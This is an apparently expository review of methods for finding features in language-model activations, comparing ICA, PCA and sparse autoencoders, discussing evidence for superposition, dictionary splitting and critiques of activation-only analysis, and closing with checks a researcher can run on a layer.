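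A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels by writing sentences that should activate each labeled component and similar ones that should not. One component in GPT-2 was labeled as responding to discussions of video games. Its activation was 21.5 on advice not to fight before the dragon appears, and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about not leaving before dinner. The second expert found 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported.

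These figures are impressive, and the contrasting sentences make them stronger evidence than labels based on top examples alone. But the experts did not label principal components, SAE latents or random directions by the same procedure, so the audit can't show that ICA is better than any of these. The second expert also knew the first label before testing it.

ICA's search criterion may favour components that are easy to label. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs by starting with the target token alone and adding earlier tokens until the component ranked among the strongest. Components with higher kurtosis needed less context (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). A method that looks for non-Gaussian directions will therefore tend to find narrow patterns visible in a few words, the kind that people and language models describe most easily.

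In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA on all three models. PCA and ICA have the same limit on the number of directions, and Liu and Han split each component from both methods into a positive and a negative latent. When ICA keeps all the dimensions, it differs from PCA mainly in the final rotation, so the gain must come from choosing that rotation by non-Gaussianity. The comparison with SAEs is harder to interpret because dictionaries of very different quality can have nearly the same probing scores.

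ICA had higher TPP scores than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of latents. When it removed more, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes scored higher. This is partly because ICA's basis is small. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so ICA gives at most 1,536 positive and negative latents, and removing 500 of them removes about a third of the basis.

ICA's advantage at small numbers deserves little weight, because Chanin found TPP noisiest and least related to recovery there. *SAEBench* also reports that TPP scores tend to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 active latents per input, far above the usual 20 to 200. ICA components are non-zero on practically every input, so ICA may score higher for the same reason, but this is hard to tell without PCA in the TPP comparison. Liu and Han cite the audit and advise against relying on TPP alone.

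### Overlap between ICA and SAE directions

If ICA and SAEs both recovered true features, each ICA component should have a close match among the much more numerous SAE directions. For each component, Liu and Han found the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity. Most matches were moderate. Among the components in the human audit, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and the best matches were between 0.68 and 0.75.

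A match of 0.43 is well above chance, since the closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. But it is well below the overlap of about 0.85 between components and features in the earlier example, which used the symmetric version of FastICA, as Liu and Han did. If the SAE directions were correct, requiring components to be perpendicular after whitening would not by itself explain such a large gap.

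The activations also show partial overlap. In each model, the SAE latent nearest to the component with the median match was active on the passage where that component had its strongest reading, while the latent nearest to the component with the worst match was inactive on that component's strongest passage. One of these worst-matched components, from GPT-2, had a similarity of only 0.10 to its nearest SAE direction but still had a label, which concerned water and removal.

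SAE latents mostly peak on a single token, while an ICA component can stay active across several. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component in GPT-2 stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This pattern fits two explanations equally well. The component could be a single feature for financial contexts that the SAE has split, or it could be a mixture of several features that tend to occur together, which ICA has merged because it has too few components to separate them.

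The SAE directions are not a reliable standard for deciding between these explanations. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose which found that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different random seed.

### Interpretable directions and missing features

ICA's good results are compatible with its limit of d components, which Liu and Han acknowledge. They recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer, to help decide where training an SAE is worthwhile. Training SAEs can take far more compute; Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

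The human audit estimates precision, the share of returned directions that are meaningful. Recovering a layer's features also requires high recall, the share of all features that appear among the returned directions. In the layer with 6,144 features and 768 dimensions, a basis made up entirely of true features would have perfect precision and pass the audit, but its recall would be only 12.5%.

Explanation scores average only over directions that the researcher already has, so whichever method is used, they don't penalize missing features. The recovery measure in Chanin's synthetic test has the same limitation. The perfect dictionary there scores 1.0 although it omits 12,288 of the 16,384 features.

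Sparse probing measures recall, but over an unrepresentative set of properties. *SAEBench* acknowledges that its labelled tasks cover only a small part of what a language model represents. Languages, professions and news topics are common in text, so their features are likely to be prominent enough for ICA to find even with a few hundred components. This may be why a basis of 768 directions can compete with an SAE of about 30,000 on these tasks. An overcomplete dictionary should have the greatest advantage on rare features, such as those for particular people or obscure subjects, but few labelled datasets cover them.

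A larger dictionary makes higher recall possible but doesn't guarantee it. The extra latents can represent fragments of a common feature or frequent combinations of features, and both kinds of latent may be easy to describe. The low agreement between training runs could mean that each SAE recovers a different part of a very large set of features, or that many of its latents divide up the same activations arbitrarily.

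## Checking whether a layer holds more features than dimensions

The counting argument against PCA and ICA applies only to layers where n is greater than d. If a layer with 768 dimensions represents 500 features along independent directions, some basis separates them all, and an overcomplete dictionary is unnecessary. Toy networks show that superposition is possible, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes from them that it "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Garg and colleagues show that a layer can hold exponentially many sparse features. Neither result shows that a particular layer of a language model holds more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no report of how many features per dimension a decoder can recover from a trained network.

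### What a count would require

Shi and colleagues propose a measure called the packing degree. A researcher first fixes a layer, a list of candidate features, a distribution of inputs, a class of decoders and an error tolerance ε. The researcher then finds the largest set of listed features such that every feature direction in the set overlaps at least one other and a single decoder explains at least 1 − ε of each feature's variance. The packing degree is the size of this set divided by d, the layer's number of dimensions. A value above 1 would establish superposition for those features. A value below 1 is harder to establish, because the researcher must show that no permitted decoder does better, and the list may omit features that the layer represents.

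These conditions are easiest to meet at the input and output of a language model, where the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, so n is far above d if each token counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues describe measurements of this kind on the output weights of open models. These measurements do not cover the middle layers, where researchers usually want to find features and have no ready-made list of them.

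### Counting what probes can read

One way to get a list is to train a linear probe for each of many properties and count the successes. But the d/n limit on the share of variance that linear readouts explain also limits how many uncorrelated properties this method can find. If every probe explains at least 90% of its property's variance, the maximum is d/0.9, or 853 in 768 dimensions. If more probes than that succeed, some of the properties must be correlated, as "mentions a dog" and "mentions a pet" are.

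Probes that only classify a property as present or absent can exceed this limit because thresholding is nonlinear. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the property. Garg and colleagues define a feature's value as depending only on the input text, so a feature in their sense can exist without any model. Shi and colleagues note that many functions of the input can be read linearly even from randomly initialized networks.

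Shi and colleagues also describe a probing study with more specific evidence. Some neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. The summed activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the test. Superposition would produce this pattern, in which several neurons together identify a feature that none of them identifies alone. But the researchers did not try to show that there were more features than neurons, and a compound word might itself be a combination of simpler features.

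### Dictionaries that keep growing

SAEs seem to give a more direct count. If an SAE has 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and half of those latents are interpretable, there are eight interpretable directions per dimension. Shi and colleagues report that one dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active.

However, these numbers describe dictionaries, whose size researchers choose. According to the Gemma Scope release, 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features, because many probably overlap. Interpretability is also weak evidence that a latent is a feature. In a test on the language model BERT, cited by Shi and colleagues, annotators looked for patterns in the sentences with the largest readings along a direction. They found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions,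 but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. SAEs trained on random transformers can also have high explanation scores.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tries to measure superposition from how an SAE distributes its activity over latents. It calculates the entropy of that distribution and converts it into an effective number of features. This number is only as reliable as the SAE, because it would double if each latent split into two that were used equally, even though the network would be unchanged.

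Such splitting is common. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent splitting into separate latents for question marks, periods and commas. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new.

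| Latents | Average active per input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. Adding a latent tended to reduce the error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, so they classed such latents as novel. Adding a latent with a closer match tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones compared with the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

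This is some of the best evidence that n exceeds d. Going from 3,072 to 98,304 latents reduced the error by 40% with almost no change in the number active. If the layer had at most 768 features, all sparse and one-dimensional, a well-trained SAE with 768 latents could represent them all, and larger ones would gain little. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which the reconstruction error fell much more slowly for pure Gaussian noise than for GPT-2 activations as the dictionary grew. Going by the fitted exponents, each doubling of the dictionary removed about 3% of the reducible error for the noise and 16% for the activations.

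The error can also keep falling as the dictionary grows because the layer has a few features that vary continuously. Suppose a quantity such as the time of year moves the activation around a circle in a plane, and only one latent is active at a time. Four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5% and sixteen leave 1.3%. Each latent would have a clear label, such as "early spring", and a larger dictionary would always contain finer ones, even though the layer uses only two dimensions to represent one quantity.

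Splitting can occur even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe synthetic data made of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. On this data, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of penalty weights.

Latents can also combine features to lower the sparsity penalty, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger one has nine latents for combinations of these same features, such as "blue square", so it has learned no new features.

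To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein combined latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and others. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many of the original latents may be partly composite, but the other 45% remains unexplained. Even 2,304 is three times the number of dimensions, but they had to choose that number too, and they conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features.

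### Uninterpretable neurons and failed PCA

Hard-to-interpret neurons and components are much weaker evidence. As earlier examples showed, PCA can fail and neurons can be polysemantic even when n is at most d, and ICA may fail only because the features are correlated.

Some representations may not consist of directions with strengths. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes an experiment in which multiplying the activations at one layer of InceptionV1 by a constant changed the network's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen", although every direction in the activation stayed the same. Other concepts may need more than one dimension. The circle of months is a possible example, though Shi and colleagues cite work showing that a network can produce such a circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

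A compositional code gives the same symptoms with very few variables. Suppose ten neurons each output 1 or −1, and each of 1,024 memorized items has its own pattern of signs. Each neuron is positive for 512 unrelated items, so it looks polysemantic. If the items are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't single out any of them. But the code has only ten binary variables, one for each neuron. An SAE with 1,024 latents could still represent it perfectly with one latent active at a time, because each item's pattern has a dot product of 10 with itself and at most 8 with any other pattern.

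According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the extreme versions of such codes, which pack information into the binary digits of a single number, are too delicate for training to produce. Its author still expects superposition to cause much of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. The alternatives are a reason to test for superposition directly.

### Fifty attributes or a thousand animals

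The most serious objection to counting SAE latents is that sparse directions may describe the data well without being the variables the model uses. For example, a network that draws animals on request might have early layers that work out which animal to draw and summarize it with fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. Its later layers would draw from those numbers alone. At a 100-dimensional layer in between, the model would compute with fifty variables, so n would be half of d.

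An SAE trained on this layer's activations for 1,000 kinds of animal will probably learn latents for giraffes, elephants and so on, because one latent per animal incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than many attribute latents. Suppose the fifty attribute directions are perpendicular and an animal's activation vector has length one, spread equally over all of them. Each attribute then has a coefficient of 0.14, which gives a total L1 penalty of 7.1, while a single latent for the whole animal gives a penalty of 1. A larger dictionary could also add a latent for fat giraffes.

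All 1,000 animals would pass the packing test. Two random directions in fifty dimensions typically overlap by about 0.14, so a simple threshold can identify each animal, and the packing degree would be 10. But the later layers have no variable for "giraffe". Setting the fifty attributes to a unicorn's values would make these layers draw a unicorn, even though the data contained none and no latent represents one. In this case, an overcomplete dictionary represents the animals instead of the attributes, which are the model's actual variables. ICA might find the attributes if they are independent and non-Gaussian.

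As defenders of SAEs have replied, a language model differs from this network because it performs a great many tasks, only a few of which matter for any one input. It rarely needs to track the height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb at the same time. Even if each task uses only a few variables, the variables for all the tasks together could far outnumber the dimensions. They would also be sparse, because each task matters for only a small share of inputs.

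A limited dictionary size also helps the SAE find the compact variables. With 50,000 latents, an SAE could represent fifty attributes for each of 1,000 tasks, or 1,000 separate objects for each of only fifty tasks. With the second option, the SAE would leave out most tasks and reconstruct their activations badly. This reply makes superposition plausible in language models, but it doesn't show which latents in a trained SAE correspond to the model's variables.

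A model might also use both descriptions. Some of its computations could look up facts about elephants while others read only the size attribute, whichever animal is present. The activation vector equals a weighted sum of animal directions and also a weighted sum of attribute directions. Adding the two sums would count everything twice, so no single dictionary can have both sets of variables as its coefficients. Critics of this example object that an elephant is not a separate feature if it has no identity apart from its attributes. Whether n is 50, 1,000 or 1,050 depends on how one settles that dispute.

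### The case against decomposing activations alone

In 2025 a group of interpretability researchers generalized from such examples. They argued, using four cases, that methods which examine a layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and SAEs, are likely to find features of the activations and miss features of the model.

In the first case, a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but treats them as unrelated. The curve appears in the activations even though the model does not use it. In the second, the activations follow a curve through ten dimensions. An SAE may cover it with 500 latents, while the model uses 100 directions that are closer together where its task needs more precision. The third case combines colours and shapes. If later layers read colour and shape separately, latents for "blue square" and "red circle" are the wrong units, even though they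 are sparser.

The fourth case doesn't depend on sparsity. Suppose a layer uses ten ReLU neurons to approximate x² from x, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs. That sum is the feature, and the other nine dimensions are by-products of computing it. The distribution of the ten outputs doesn't distinguish the feature's direction from the others, so neither PCA nor an SAE is likely to find it. In a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, the ten-dimensional subspaces would overlap, and many by-products could look like meaningful features.

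Several researchers replied that the first problem is manageable, because one can check whether changing a feature affects the output. They argued that the second and third problems are often harmless, because they only change the level of detail. Someone who knows the effects of "red square" and "red circle" can work out the effect of red, and knowing that a layer represents these concepts is valuable even if the model divides them differently. Giving each combination its own latent also requires many more latents as the number of options grows. For example, 100 colours and 100 shapes would need 10,000 latents instead of 200.

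The critics answered that the same defence would justify using individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, and every linear feature is some combination of them, so the hard part is finding the right combinations. If that requires information from later layers, the decomposition should include that information from the start. The critics accept that their cases do not prove activation-only methods must fail.

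*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs trained on combinations of known features learned the combinations. A commenter on the post considered this a success, because the activations contained no trace of the original choice of features. That is a fair defense of the SAE, but it also supports critics of activation-only methods. If the features a model uses can't be determined from its activations, a better activation-only method won't find them.

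A real model also shows evidence of the problem. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE with 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Removing that direction's information after the first token barely changed the model's output. A second SAE, whose training also rewarded preserving the model's output and later activations, had only two latents around that direction.

### Adding gradients and weights

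Like that second SAE, gradients can give a decomposition information about how the model uses a layer. They measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons is exactly the direction that the next layer reads. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes a simple way to combine gradients with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The method multiplies each direction's singular value by the average gradient of the output along it, then keeps the directions with the highest products. This can demote a prominent direction that later layers ignore. But the method still chooses from at most d perpendicular directions, so it doesn't solve superposition.

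Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output learned different latents from different random seeds, so preserving a model's behaviour does not determine a unique dictionary.

A model's weights can help test features that an SAE has already found. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that describing a feature by the texts that activate it reveals only a correlation. It proposes predicting a feature's role from how its direction interacts with the weights, then removing the feature to check the prediction.

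*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes a model's weights rather than its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices. There can be more of these than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. The simple matrices are trained so that only a few are necessary on any input, and so that the output stays about the same when an adversary chooses which of the unnecessary ones to remove, wholly or partly.

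This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose one piece handled colour for red squares and a second repeated the same computation for red circles. Because all the pieces must add up to the original weights, a third piece would have to cancel the duplicate. On a red square, the adversary could then remove the cancelling piece but keep the duplicate, which would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found less splitting than in comparable activation-based methods. The model is tiny by current standards, so we don't yet know how well the approach scales.

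### Checks to run on a layer

A researcher who suspects superposition can begin by training SAEs of several sizes, including one with no more latents than the layer has dimensions. Stitching shows which latents in the larger SAEs add information. The researcher can also check how many dimensions a group of related latents spans, since sixteen latents that lie in a single plane probably describe one circular feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) gives a reason to compare types of SAE as well as sizes. Each type builds in assumptions about the geometry of concepts, and switching types can reveal some concepts and hide others.

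Retraining the same SAE from different random seeds shows which latents recur. Shi and colleagues reported that 94% of the latents in a 3,072-latent GPT-2 SAE had a close match in a second run, but other comparisons have found much less agreement. The runs need independent starting points, because a shared one can make them agree even when both are wrong. Individual latents may change while the subspace they span stays the same, so researchers should compare the subspaces as well as the latents.

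A few extremely large activations can distort this comparison. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that such activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance on the first principal component, which each SAE then reconstructs from a different set of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training and added it back to the reconstruction, agreement among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

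Training a second SAE on different data tests whether the latents reflect the model or the text. The 2025 critique reports that SAE features depend heavily on the training data. If a latent disappears when the data change, it may have described a pattern in the original text, or the new data may contain too few examples of a real feature. Reconstructing the same activations with both dictionaries can help distinguish these explanations.

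With enough compute, one can also retrain part of the model. Hänni and colleagues suggest reinitializing the weights on either side of a layer, retraining only those weights, and checking whether the same features reappear. A second version widens the layer. If the original layer had too few dimensions, the wider one should represent the original's most important features and add others.

Interventions test whether the model uses what the dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends editing the original activation,

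x′ = x + Ŵ(f̂′ − f̂)

where f̂ holds the SAE's original coefficients and f̂′ the edited ones. Replacing x with an edited reconstruction would also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the researcher could mistake the damage for an effect of the feature. The survey also recommends comparing the edit with equally large edits in other directions, using values that occur naturally, and measuring unintended effects. To decide between animals and attributes, the most informative edits would create combinations absent from the data, as in the unicorn example.

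Finally, the whole pipeline should be tried on a model whose features are at least partly known. Shi and colleagues cite chess-playing models, where SAE latents scored 0.48 on coverage of known board properties and linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed information that was clearly present. Synthetic data with known directions test recovery more strictly, and should include layers where n is smaller than d. If a pipeline returns 1,000 features for a layer built from fifty attributes, a similar result for a language model is not evidence of superposition.
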